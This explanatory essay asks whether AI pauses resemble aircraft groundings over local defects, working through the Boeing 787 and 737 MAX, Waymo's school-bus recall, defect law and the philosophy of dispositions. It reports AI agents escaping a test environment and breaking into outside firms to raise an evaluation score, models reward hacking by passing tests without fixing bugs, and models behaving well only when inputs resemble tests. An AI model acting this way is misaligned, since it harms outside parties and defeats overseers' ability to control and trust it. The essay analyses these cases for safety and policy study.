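# Pauses over a local defect and pauses over an uncertain general capability

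## Why the cause of a pause matters

A hold, usually called a "pause" in AI, is a stop to using, testing or developing a technology that is meant to be temporary. Its exit condition, which is what has to happen before work resumes, depends a good deal on why the work stopped.

In January 2013, regulators grounded the Boeing 787 because of its batteries, one of which had begun to smoke on an All Nippon flight over Japan, according to the Seattle television station KING 5. Engineers had a specific part to examine, and the airliner could fly again once the regulator had accepted a change to the battery system. In August 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paused some internal work on Astra, an unreleased AI model. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that recent tests had left the company unable to rule out that Astra could find and exploit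 unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI was concerned because the model had done well on the tests, not because any part of it had failed.

The battery problem was a local defect, which is a fault in an identifiable part or input that engineers can repair without remaking the rest of the artifact. Astra is a general system, meaning an AI model that performs a wide and open-ended range of tasks. Worries about such a system concern its capability (what it can do if it tries or if someone makes it try) and its dispositions (what it would tend to do in given circumstances, including ones that have not yet arisen). Many of the short holds that people remember as successes dealt with local defects. Their record may not be any guide to a pause over a general system, partly because of how developers make these models.

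### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest level of capability of its time. It consists of a program that people write and a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are set by training rather than written by hand. The program combines the weights with an input to compute an output.

Training begins with pretraining. The developer gathers an enormous body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program then computes a penalty, called the loss, equal to −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that did come next. A probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3, and a probability of 0.5 gives about 0.7. The program calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, adjusts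 all the weights slightly, and repeats the process. After trillions of tokens, the model predicts text well. It has also learned grammar, facts, programming and a good deal about how people argue and deceive, though nobody entered any of this item by item.

In reinforcement learning, which comes later, developers set the model tasks, let it make many attempts, and score each attempt with a grader, which may be a person, a set of automatic tests or another model. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. This stage matters more than it used to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, says that earlier gains came largely from making models bigger, while recent gains have come increasingly from work done after pretraining and from extra computing power at the time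 of use.

A grader can score only what it is able to check. Suppose the task is to repair a program and the grader runs a set of tests on the result. A model that fixes the bug gets full marks, but so does a model that finds a trick to pass the tests with the bug still in place. In both cases, training reinforces whatever in the weights produced the attempt, so two models with the same marks can have different dispositions. The trick is an example of reward hacking, in which a model collects the reward without achieving what the developer intended. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists reward hacking among the behaviours that become more dangerous as models improve.

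In *An Alien Mind*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argued that modern AI is "grown more than designed". Fortune (2026) quotes his inference that "we cannot assume it adheres to human principles by default." This also makes AI harder to repair than ordinary software. When an ordinary program misbehaves, an engineer can usually trace the output to a line of code and change it, whereas a researcher can read every weight in a frontier model and still not know which of them make it cheat on a test.

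### What a developer can pause

People who speak of "pausing AI" may have quite different stoppages in mind, and the differences affect which harms a pause can prevent.

A developer can pause training by delaying the pretraining of its next model or by interrupting reinforcement learning on a current one. Either delays the arrival of a more capable model and leaves existing models running. In 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, and Anthropic delayed a pretraining run by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had caused the delay.

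A pause can also apply to internal use, because companies run their models in-house for testing, coding and AI research well before customers see them. The August stop on some Astra work was a pause on internal use. Anthropic has adopted a narrower one on a trial basis, which Lotz also describes. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company waits 14 days before using it in research meant to make future models more capable.

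Finally, a developer can withhold release. This is most like grounding an aircraft, since the public can't use the model, but the company may still be running it internally, whereas a grounded 787 is out of service. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into at least two outside firms, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, in order to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. This happened during testing, so withholding release alone would not have prevented it. OpenAI's later *Path to Astra* (2026) distinguishes harm by malicious users from harm by a model acting without authorisation, and treats the second as a danger during development as well as after release.

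A hold on release can also come too late. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that nobody can recall such a model afterwards. An airline regulator does not face that problem.

### The argument in numbered premises

Much of the interest in AI pauses concerns transformative AI, meaning AI able to change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. The argument that past holds are a poor model for a pause in its development can be set out like this:

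1. The short technical holds that worked mostly removed a discrete fault.
2. They worked because people could find the fault, repair it and check the repair within the hold.
3. The worry behind a pause in transformative AI is the unknown capability and dispositions of a general system, which may contain no such fault.

Therefore a short AI pause cannot be expected to work in the same way.

The pattern in the first two premises is familiar in aviation. When regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, the business journal Knowledge at Wharton asked an expert named Meyer about precedents. Meyer cited the 1979 grounding of the DC-10 after a fatal crash. People had been concerned about the aircraft's design, but investigators traced the trouble to "a very specific maintenance problem". Once this was fixed, the aircraft stayed in service for a long time. Meyer thought Boeing would be hoping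 for an equally specific fix for the MAX.

One such case illustrates premise 1 but does not establish it. The premise is a claim about history, and several successful holds that began before anyone knew of a fault would weaken it. Premise 2 is harder to test because it concerns why the holds worked. A hold can end with a repair even if much of its benefit came from something simpler, such as nobody flying in the meantime.

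Premise 3 depends on the word "may". A general system can have local defects, at least in the process that produces it. A badly written grader that rewards cheating is a discrete fault in an input to training, and a developer can rewrite it in an afternoon. But the developer cannot assume that a model already trained under the old grader will stop cheating. If researchers could reliably locate a bad disposition in the weights and remove it, an AI pause would start to resemble the battery case. Premise 3 also covers capability, where the idea of a fault fits even less well. The same skill at finding security flaws is useful to people who defend computer systems and dangerous when attackers have it.

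The conclusion is modest, since it denies only that a short AI pause would work *in the same way* as the holds in the record. People sometimes go further and conclude that such a pause would be useless. The three premises do not support this, even if all of them are true. The stronger conclusion needs another premise:

4. A hold helps only by repair.

Strictly, the argument also needs a stronger version of premise 3, that the system in fact contains nothing a short pause could repair. Someone who rejects premise 4 can accept everything else and still favour a pause. A pause keeps people away from a hazard while it lasts. It may give researchers time to measure what a system can do, or engineers time to build containment, which limits the harm from a behaviour without removing its cause. Governments and rival companies might use it to agree on rules. None of these measures repairs the system,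 and whether they would achieve much within a few weeks is an empirical question.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for slowing down because of what researchers could learn in the meantime, a benefit that doesn't require a faulty part in any particular model. Amodei writes that the question about a pause was always "what would you do with the extra time?", and that in 2023 there was no good answer. Models were then too weak to deceive or to act coherently in the world, so studying them for alignment (making a model's dispositions match what its developers and users intend) was like doing human psychology on bacteria. Amodei now regards current models as a rich source of insight into how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, and believes that an extra year or two spent on alignment, before models reach critical capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

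The benefit would also take years. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks even Amodei's horizon is far too short. Making the risk very small would, in Lifland's view, take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align an AI that exceeds human abilities. Both time estimates are judgements, and neither is a reason to expect much from six weeks. Rejecting premise 4 therefore doesn't settle how long a useful pause would have to be.

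### Who has drawn the contrast

*Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, posted on LessWrong by jacobjacob, illustrates the difference between a local defect and an uncertain general capability. Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, described how society ordinarily copes with flawed AI: a company deploys a system, people find that it is biased and complain, and the company fixes it. Elmore, who organises protests for an AI pause, asked what happens if a powerful system's early mistakes are too big to correct that way. She wanted developers to have to prove safety before proceeding, and was not sure that there is a safe way to learn whether advanced AI is safe. Miles agreed that AI able to automate research and pursue its own goals would be a different case from ordinary technology.

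The commenter compared building such AI to boarding a plane to visit family when the engineers put the chance of catastrophic failure above 10%, but added, "The analogy breaks down when it comes to trying to fix the plane." The commenter argued that engineers know what makes an aeroplane fly but nobody has that sort of knowledge about AI, so the plane should stay on the ground until somebody does. This is an argument for a long pause, which would end when people understand AI rather than when they repair a fault. Elmore also had in mind a delay of some decades.

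In the replies, another reader suggested that narrow AI, built for a single function, is like texting the family instead of flying, and that a pause should not cover it. The commenter was wary of fine distinctions, since a developer might present a very capable system as technically narrow. Somebody has to decide which models to stop in a pause over general capability, and defend that decision, whereas a defective part largely determines which aircraft to ground.

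Connor Leahy, an AI researcher who has long warned about advanced AI, said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that people imagine someone at OpenAI programmed ChatGPT and knows how to fix it when it produces something bad, but that no such person exists. Leahy's claim that we don't understand these systems "at all" is too strong for 2026. OpenAI runs detectors on its models' internal activity during training, which would be pointless if that activity were wholly opaque. But being able to detect a worrying pattern doesn't mean knowing how to remove it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still calls the inner workings of models "poorly understood".

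A contrary view is that good engineering practice carries over to AI rather well. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong, and that the right choices can make the risk very small. If that is correct, a pause in AI has something like a list of work to complete, and premise 3 is much weaker. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls this the "Operational Excellence Theory of Alignment" and complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, so the disagreement is mainly about more capable future systems.

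### Why the question became practical in 2026

For some years this was fairly hypothetical, because no leading developer was proposing to stop. Axios traces the change through a few months of 2026. In April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model had found and exploited security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. In June the company became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism, and reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents became public in July, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said they had forced the company to pause its training. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies then signed a petition asking the US government to back an international framework for slowing development.

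The signatories also said that no company could risk slowing down alone, which helps explain why the pauses companies took were short. Lotz reports that Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial", reasoning that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

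## What separates a local defect from an uncertain general capability

The 787's battery trouble was plainly a local defect, and Astra's skill at breaking into computer systems plainly wasn't. Plenty of cases fall somewhere in between, and five separate tests sort them better than a single definition does. Take an aircraft with a cracked bolt in one of its engine mounts:

1. There is a standard that the artifact departs from. The drawings call for a sound bolt.
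2. The fault has a place. An inspector can point to it.
3. Someone can repair it without changing the rest. A mechanic replaces the bolt and leaves the engine alone.
4. A check tells the repaired artifact from the unrepaired one. A scan finds a crack in the old bolt and none in the new one.
5. People can trust the rest of the system in the meantime. A crack in this bolt is no reason to doubt the radio.

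Without a standard, people may not agree that anything is wrong. How long the work takes depends largely on where the fault is and how easy it is to repair. The check sets the condition for ending the hold, and trust in the rest of the system determines how much else has to stop.

### Defects in law

American courts have to decide what counts as a defect when someone sues a manufacturer over an injury. Many follow the categories in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, a summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. It distinguishes manufacturing defects, design defects, and inadequate instructions or warnings.

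A product has a manufacturing defect when it "departs from its intended design", no matter how careful the maker was. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter for law students, includes a Texas case on how specific a plaintiff has to be. In 1999, Tiburicio Ledesma's nearly new Ford pickup hit two parked cars, and its rear axle assembly came apart. Ledesma argued that a faulty assembly had caused the crash, while Ford argued that the crash had broken the assembly. A jury awarded Ledesma $215,380. The Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial in 2007 because the trial judge had not asked the jurors whether the truck deviated from Ford's specifications. The court held that Ledesma had to identify a specific defect and rule out other causes, not just show a malfunction. This amounts to passing the tests of standard and place.

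A product has a design defect when the design itself is at fault, even if every unit matches the drawings. Under the Restatement, a design is defective if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and omitting it makes the product not reasonably safe. That comparison is awkward for a frontier model. An engineer can draw a better bracket and explain why it is stronger, but a different training process would produce a different model, and nobody will know that model's dispositions until a developer has trained and tested it. Safeguards around a model, such as filters on its output, would be easier to compare.

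Some states still judge a product by whether it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. This test doesn't require identifying a fault or a better design, but critics find it vague. Clune (2024) reports in *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* that about half the states have dropped or restricted the test in favour of weighing a design's risks against its usefulness.

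Aviation regulators use a looser standard. Under the federal rules in eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a directive when it finds that "an unsafe condition exists in the product" and is likely to exist or develop in others of the same type design. The rules do not define "unsafe condition" or require the agency to know its cause. A review board inside the agency makes that judgement, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives (ADs)*. The directive binds everyone who operates the product, and it can require inspections or repairs or limit how people use the aircraft. When an operator wants to fly the aircraft to a repair shop, the FAA applies the test of trust in the rest of the system to that one flight. It often gives permission, but may refuse if it decides that the aircraft can't make the trip safely.

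The difference makes sense, because a court is deciding who should pay for an accident that has happened, while the FAA is deciding whether anyone should keep flying. A hold is much more like the FAA's decision, so pausing an AI system before anyone had found a fault in it would not be odd by the standards of aviation law. The condition about other products of the same type also applies to AI, because copies of a model share weights, and a disposition that testers find in one copy is present in all of them.

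### Uncertainty about capability, disposition and effects

When nobody can point to a fault in a general system, people may worry about what it can do, what it would do, or how its use would affect the world.

OpenAI stopped some Astra work in August over capability. A successful test proves that a system can do a task, but a failed one may only mean that the testers gave it too little time or the wrong tools. Comparing the model against a standard doesn't work well either, since the developer was trying to make a capable model.

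The July break-ins by OpenAI's agents raised a question about disposition, because people were troubled less by the agents' skill at hacking than by their readiness to use it on outside companies. A developer can set a standard for disposition by writing down how it wants a model to behave, but it usually doesn't know where in the weights to look for the problem.

The effects of a general capability depend on people outside the laboratory. A developer could know exactly how good a model was at finding security flaws, and that it would always obey its user, and still not know whether attackers or defenders would gain more from it. That would depend on who got access first, how quickly software companies fixed their products and what rival developers released. The developer couldn't settle these questions by examining or repairing the model.

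Progress on one of these uncertainties can make another less pressing. If a developer has good evidence that a model cannot break into a bank, it matters less whether the model would try. Such inability is harder to establish for a general system than for a narrow one, because a general system might be able to do so many other things.

### How a disposition can exist without showing itself

A drinking glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Philosophers have struggled to explain what this means, and some of their difficulties resemble those of testing an AI model. The simplest proposal in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) is that an object is disposed to do *M* in circumstances *C* if and only if it would do *M* if *C* occurred.

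A glass packed well enough to survive a blow seems as fragile as before, but it would not break if struck, so the proposal gives the wrong answer. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition. The philosopher C. B. Martin devised a case in which a live wire is attached to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch the wire and makes it dead at that moment. Anyone who tests the wire by touching it will find it dead. Such a disposition is called finkish, because the conditions that should reveal it also remove it.

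A filter on a model's output is a mask in this sense, because it stops harmful text from reaching the user but leaves the model as inclined to produce it as before. A model that behaves well whenever its input resembles a test is slightly different. It isn't strictly finkish, since its weights stay the same throughout, but it is disposed to misbehave in circumstances that testers find hard to reproduce. The testers' records would look much the same either way, with a long run of good behaviour and no sign of the disposition.

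Some philosophers, including Choi and Gundersen, defend the simple proposal. In their view, the packed glass is no longer disposed to break when struck, only to break when struck *without packing*. The choice of description makes little difference to a developer, who needs to know what happens without the packing either way.

Manley and Wasserman hold that an object is disposed to do *M* in *C* if it would do *M* in a suitable proportion of the fully specified cases where *C* occurs. One glass is more fragile than another if it would break in a larger proportion of the relevant cases. This gives a clear meaning to the idea that a model is somewhat inclined to cheat. But there are infinitely many cases and no obvious way to weigh them. A developer who finds that a model cheats on 1% of test tasks has weighed the cases by choosing those tasks, and customers may bring very different ones.

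Philosophers widely agree that at least some dispositions have a causal basis, such as the microstructure that makes a glass fragile. Someone who can recognise that microstructure can tell that the glass is fragile without unpacking or hitting it. If researchers could recognise the basis of a bad disposition in a model's weights, the disposition would pass the test of place, and they could look for it before the model had misbehaved.

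A disposition may also belong to more than one object. In *Finkish Dispositions*, Lewis imagines a disc that would give him a sensation of yellow if he and the disc came together. One could assign this disposition to the disc, to Lewis, or to the pair as a system. An AI agent with access to email and a payment account is likewise part of a larger system, and testing the model alone may miss what the combination tends to do.

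### Accidents in which every part works

Engineers have a version of this problem. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Nancy Leveson argues that accidents can happen even when no component fails, contrary to what many engineers assume. When the Mars Polar Lander unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced spurious signals, as engineers expected. The onboard software interpreted the signals as a landing and shut off the engines, and the spacecraft crashed. In engineering, a component fails when it doesn't perform its intended function. By that definition neither the legs nor the software failed, because both met their written requirements. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident.

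So an accident doesn't imply a faulty part, but there may still be something local to repair. Software that ignored the legs' signals until the lander was near the ground would probably have prevented the crash. The fault was in the connection between two parts, so an engineer who inspected either part alone would have found nothing wrong.

Other accidents are harder to trace to a single defect. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, and the captain had no indicator light to show they were open. The ship was moving fast in shallow water, and its undivided car deck let the water run to one side. A sister ship had once made the same crossing with its doors open and arrived safely. An indicator light would have been an easy and quite possibly sufficient local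 repair, but it would have left most of these conditions in place.

People can also locate a fault without being able to repair it. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) cites the foam that broke off the Space Shuttle's external tank during launches. NASA had known about the problem for two decades without fully understanding it, and every attempted fix had failed.

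Dulac and colleagues also give a reason to be careful about pausing a technology merely because people are uncertain about it. The Shuttle flew with more than 3,000 waivers for unresolved potential problems, and they argue that most high-risk systems would have to shut down if their operators had to resolve every uncertainty first. They also think engineers can limit the damage from accidents without foreseeing every one. For example, a ship can carry lifeboats even if nobody has listed all the ways it might sink. Both points are fair, but they help less when nobody can say how badly a system might behave, because it is then hard to know how much protection would be enough.

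### Waymo and the school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo robotaxis repeatedly drove past stopped school buses in Austin and Atlanta while the buses had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. Waymo explained why in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety regulator. Waymo's software already had features to keep the cars from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. An August 2025 release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car stopping for a school bus would sometimes determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on.

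This closely resembles one of Leveson's interaction accidents, except that no collision occurred. No physical part had broken. The recall form lists the part number as "N/A" and the estimated share of the 3,067 vehicles with the defect as 100%. Waymo updated the software on all of them between 5 and 17 November, before filing the recall in December.

The behaviour clearly departed from a standard, since the law requires drivers to stop. It is less certain that Waymo correctly located the fault. In *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on autonomous vehicle safety for about 30 years, objects that the company's account doesn't explain the many videos of cars that never visibly stopped or slowed. He speculates that Waymo had moved to end-to-end machine learning, in which a single trained system handles the whole driving task, and he expects unusual cases to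 be hard to correct in such a system. Waymo did not state in its filing how much of the behaviour was learned.

Confirming that the fix worked was harder. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo validated the update before installing it and believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers. But Austin's school district reported five more incidents in November. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported that the district also lent Waymo seven buses for a four-hour test, and that two or three more violations followed.

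One later incident had a different cause. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and asked a remote worker whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators. The number of violations after a repair is therefore not enough to show that the repair failed.

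NHTSA is still looking into Waymo's school bus incidents. In November 2026 it opened a query into 2,895 vehicles, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the software update was supposedly complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that a query is not a finding, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

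People also disagreed about whether to trust the cars in the meantime. The school district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, and in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked whether the company had done so or planned to. Waymo declined the request, pointing to its low rate of crashes that injure pedestrians. Koopman thought Waymo should keep its cars away from stopped buses until it could prove it had solved the problem, which would have restricted the cars in one situation rather than paused the whole service. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after at least 13 cases of cars driving into highway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). That is some evidence for distrusting the rest of the system, though the two problems may be unrelated.

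### A bolt, a drug and an employee

An airline might ground an aircraft because of a cracked bolt. A company might suspend a drug trial because two volunteers have developed liver trouble. A firm might hire an accountant with excellent references but withhold control of its bank accounts because nobody there has seen how the accountant behaves with other people's money.

| Test | Cracked bolt | New drug | New employee |
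|---|---|---|---|
| Departs from a standard | Yes | Partly: it matches its formula but may harm patients | No: the employee has done nothing wrong |
| Has a place | Yes | Partly: doctors can see the injury but may not know the mechanism | No |
| Repair leaves the rest alone | Yes | Seldom: a changed molecule is a new drug, though a lower dose may help | No: there is nothing to repair |
| A check shows success | Yes, quickly | Yes, but it takes many patients | Weakly: good conduct under supervision proves little |
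| Rest can be trusted | Yes | Partly: other organs may be at risk | Partly: the employee can do other work |

The drug doesn't belong with either the bolt or the employee. Drugs are difficult to handle in law too, and the American Law Institute's Restatement has special rules for them. Waymo's recall would also fall in the middle, because the answer is clearly yes for the standard but disputed or partial on the other tests. The difference between a local defect and an uncertain general capability is therefore one of degree, and a case can be near one end on some tests and near the other on the rest.

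A frontier model is most like the employee, who fails nearly every test. Firms hire people anyway, but they require a second signature on large payments and widen an employee's authority as the record of good conduct grows. These measures don't repair the employee, but an employer knows a good deal about how accountants generally behave, and a dishonest one can do only limited damage before somebody notices. Developers have much less experience with frontier models, and thousands of copies of one model may be working at once, all with the same dispositions.

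Cases can also become more like local defects as people learn more about them. The lander's fault would have been easy to repair once someone had noticed the interaction.

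## Holds over a battery, a sensor input and a viral vector

The Boeing 787 was grounded after two batteries burned, and it returned to service about three months later with a redesigned battery system. Neither American nor Japanese investigators ever found out what had gone wrong inside the batteries, so a hold can be short even when engineers don't find the fault. With the 737 MAX and an early gene therapy, people found the cause fairly quickly but took much longer to find a remedy they could trust.

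### The Boeing 787

Each 787 carries two lithium-ion batteries of the same model, each with eight cells. The main battery backs up the aircraft's electrical systems, and the other starts the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that generates electricity. On 7 January 2013, cleaners noticed smoke in a Japan Airlines 787 parked at a gate in Boston, and a mechanic found two flames at the auxiliary battery. Firefighters took about an hour and forty minutes to put the fire out, according to *Lessons Learned from the Boeing 787 Incidents* (2013), the record of a hearing held by the U.S. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure.

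Nine days later, the main battery failed on the All Nippon flight as it climbed through 32,000 feet. According to the Japan Transport Safety Board's *Aircraft Serious Incident Investigation Report* (2014), the crew landed at Takamatsu 20 minutes after the warning, and four people suffered minor injuries in the evacuation. Both Japanese airlines stopped flying the aircraft, and the FAA grounded it the same day. The agency told operators to modify the battery system before flying again, although no modification was available yet.

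Boeing submitted a plan on 17 February. The FAA approved it on 12 March, authorised test flights on 25 March and accepted the finished design on 19 April. A new directive took effect on 26 April, 100 days after the grounding began, and by 5 June all 50 aircraft in service had the new system. Boeing told the committee that the work had taken more than 200,000 engineering hours.

Those hours did not reveal the root cause. In the NTSB's *Auxiliary Power Unit Battery Fire* (2014), investigators ruled out overcharging, outside heat and several other explanations for the Boston fire. They concluded that a short circuit inside cell 5 or cell 6 had set off thermal runaway, an uncontrollable rise in temperature and pressure, which then spread to the neighbouring cells. The heat had destroyed any evidence of what caused the short circuit, and laboratory tests were inconclusive.

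Investigators found several possible causes of the short circuit. At the factory of GS Yuasa, the Japanese company that made the batteries, they saw welding throw off metal particles near open cells. The company flattened its round cell windings by hand, which can wrinkle them, and its scanner was too coarse to reveal the wrinkles. The Japan Transport Safety Board also considered deposits of lithium metal, which can form when a battery charges in the cold. Both failures happened in January, as did a third a year later. But the board thought such deposits were unlikely to have caused the short circuit on their own.

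Investigators had more success in explaining how the damage spread. During development, GS Yuasa had driven a steel nail through one cell to create a short circuit. The cell smoked but its neighbours did not vent, and Boeing concluded that a short circuit in one cell would not spread. The Japan Transport Safety Board noted that the test battery had lacked the ground wire that connects its case to the aircraft. In repeat tests, the runaway spread only when the wire was attached. With the wire in place, a swollen cell that touched a metal bar could send a large current through the case, and the resulting arcs heated the other cells.

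Boeing's estimate of the risk was also far too low. Boeing predicted one venting cell in every 10 million flight hours, based on about 14,000 industrial cells with no recorded failures. The fleet had two such events in fewer than 52,000 hours. If the prediction had been correct, the chance of two or more in that time would have been about 1 in 74,000. The Japanese board criticised the calculation for using a confidence level of 60% rather than the usual 90% or 95%. But that choice changes the estimate only about threefold, and the observed rate was nearly 400 times the predicted one. The larger mistake was probably to assume that cells with a different chemistry and use could predict the failure rate of those on the aircraft.

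### A remedy without a root cause

The FAA did not wait for an explanation. In the directive that let the 787 fly again, the FAA (2013) acknowledged that investigators had not determined the cause of either failure. It required three layers of protection instead:

1. Boeing made it less likely that any one cell would fail. It insulated each cell electrically, fitted locking nuts to the terminals, improved drainage, narrowed the operating voltage range and tightened the manufacturing tests.
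2. It made a failure less likely to spread, by adding insulation between the cells and heat-resistant sleeves around the wiring.
3. It put the whole battery in a sealed stainless-steel enclosure. If a battery fails, a metal disc bursts and lets the heat and gas escape through a titanium duct to the outside of the aircraft.

The measures in the first layer are repairs of a sort, but they address possible causes rather than a known one. Michael Sinnett, Boeing's chief engineer for the 787, told reporters in Tokyo that the company had identified more than 80 potential causal factors and addressed all of them. The other two layers are for containment and would work about equally well whatever the cause. Sinnett put most weight on the enclosure. "In some ways it almost doesn't matter what the root cause was," he said, according to the Deccan Herald.

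Improving a part without knowing why it failed is ordinary engineering. Sinnett told AINonline (2013) that aircraft parts often fail for reasons nobody understands, and that engineers improve them anyway. The changes to the battery added about 150 pounds to each aircraft, cancelling roughly all the weight Boeing had saved by choosing lithium-ion batteries over the older nickel-cadmium type.

Containment also gave the FAA something to test. Engineers could not show they had removed an unknown cause, but they could make a cell fail on purpose and see whether the damage stayed in the box. Sinnett told the committee that Boeing had to develop new methods to make a battery fail the way those on the aircraft had. The NTSB later judged this testing consistent with its recommendations for lithium-ion batteries in general.

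On 14 January 2014, a technician preparing a Japan Airlines 787 for departure from Narita, near Tokyo, saw white smoke coming from under the fuselage. The Japan Civil Aviation Bureau's *Assessment Report* (2014) states that one battery cell had overheated and vented. The other seven still worked, whereas all eight had suffered heat damage in each of the earlier failures. The area outside the enclosure was clean, and the battery could still have supplied the voltage needed for flight. The bureau concluded that the second and third layers had worked as intended. It could not identify the cause of the short circuit this time either, even though most of the battery was intact.

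The first layer had failed, as FlightGlobal noted, since its purpose was to prevent cells from overheating. It may still have made failures rarer, but the Japan Transport Safety Board counted only three events in under 250,000 flight hours, which is too few to tell. Two occurred in the first 52,000 hours and one in the fewer than 200,000 that followed. If the true rate had never changed, at least two of the three would still fall in that first period more than one time in ten. Regulators also ground aircraft after a bad run, and a bad run is often followed by a better one whether or not anyone intervenes.

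The bureau asked Boeing to improve the cells further, mainly for the public's peace of mind, but Boeing said it remained confident in the existing changes. Negroni, an aviation journalist, reported in late 2014 that several more batteries had emitted smoke since the redesign, and that a Qatar Airways 787 had diverted that October. An FAA spokeswoman called such failures a "non-event". AeroInside's *United B788 near Paris on Nov 13th 2017, main battery overheated* (2017) reports that the crew of a United 787 descending towards Paris got a warning that the main battery had overheated. An overheated battery had led to the grounding of every 787 in the world in 2013, but Wandr.me's *The 787 battery incident you probably didn't hear about* relays a report that the NTSB did not consider the 2017 incident reportable.

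Whether anyone found the root cause depends partly on whether one looks at the cells or the whole battery. Nobody knows what happened inside the cells. At the level of the battery, the explanation is clear. The NTSB's *Boeing 787 Battery Fire* attributes the incident to Boeing's failure to design for the worst effects of a short circuit and the FAA's failure to notice. The missing barriers were themselves a defect, and Boeing added them. The 787 therefore still counts as a local defect, although the hold ended without the usual kind of successful repair, in which somebody finds what broke and fixes it.

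The case therefore shows that a hold can succeed even when no one has found the root cause. That was possible here because engineers knew roughly how much heat and gas eight cells could release, so they could build a box strong enough to contain both. Without an estimate of how bad a failure could get, they could not have decided how strong to make the box.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

When regulators grounded the 737 MAX in March 2019, Boeing already knew which piece of software it wanted to change. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, and they tend to push the nose up when the aircraft is already flying nose-high. Boeing added a program called MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, to counteract this. The program depended on the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. A single wrong reading could set off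 this sequence:

1. The MAX has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any given flight.
2. If that sensor gave a high reading while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS treated the nose as dangerously high, even if the aircraft was flying level.
3. It tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. One activation could move it by up to 2.5 degrees in about ten seconds.
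4. The pilots could reverse the movement with a switch on the control column. Five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS would start again if the reading was still high.
5. If the pilots did not reverse each movement fully, the effects added up, until pulling back on the column was no longer enough to raise the nose.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A recently replaced sensor had been reading about 21 degrees too high, and MCAS had pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The FAA left the MAX in service and ordered airlines to remind pilots how to cut power to the stabiliser's motor while Boeing worked on the software. After the crash, the agency estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. In March 2019, a similar failure brought down Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, killing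 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the MAX within days, with the FAA among the last.

The five months between the two 737 MAX crashes are a strong reason to doubt that a hold helps only by giving engineers time to make repairs. Engineers understood the hazard reasonably well after the first crash and had begun to correct it. A grounding in November 2018 would have saved the people on the Ethiopian flight even if Boeing had done no further work on the software.

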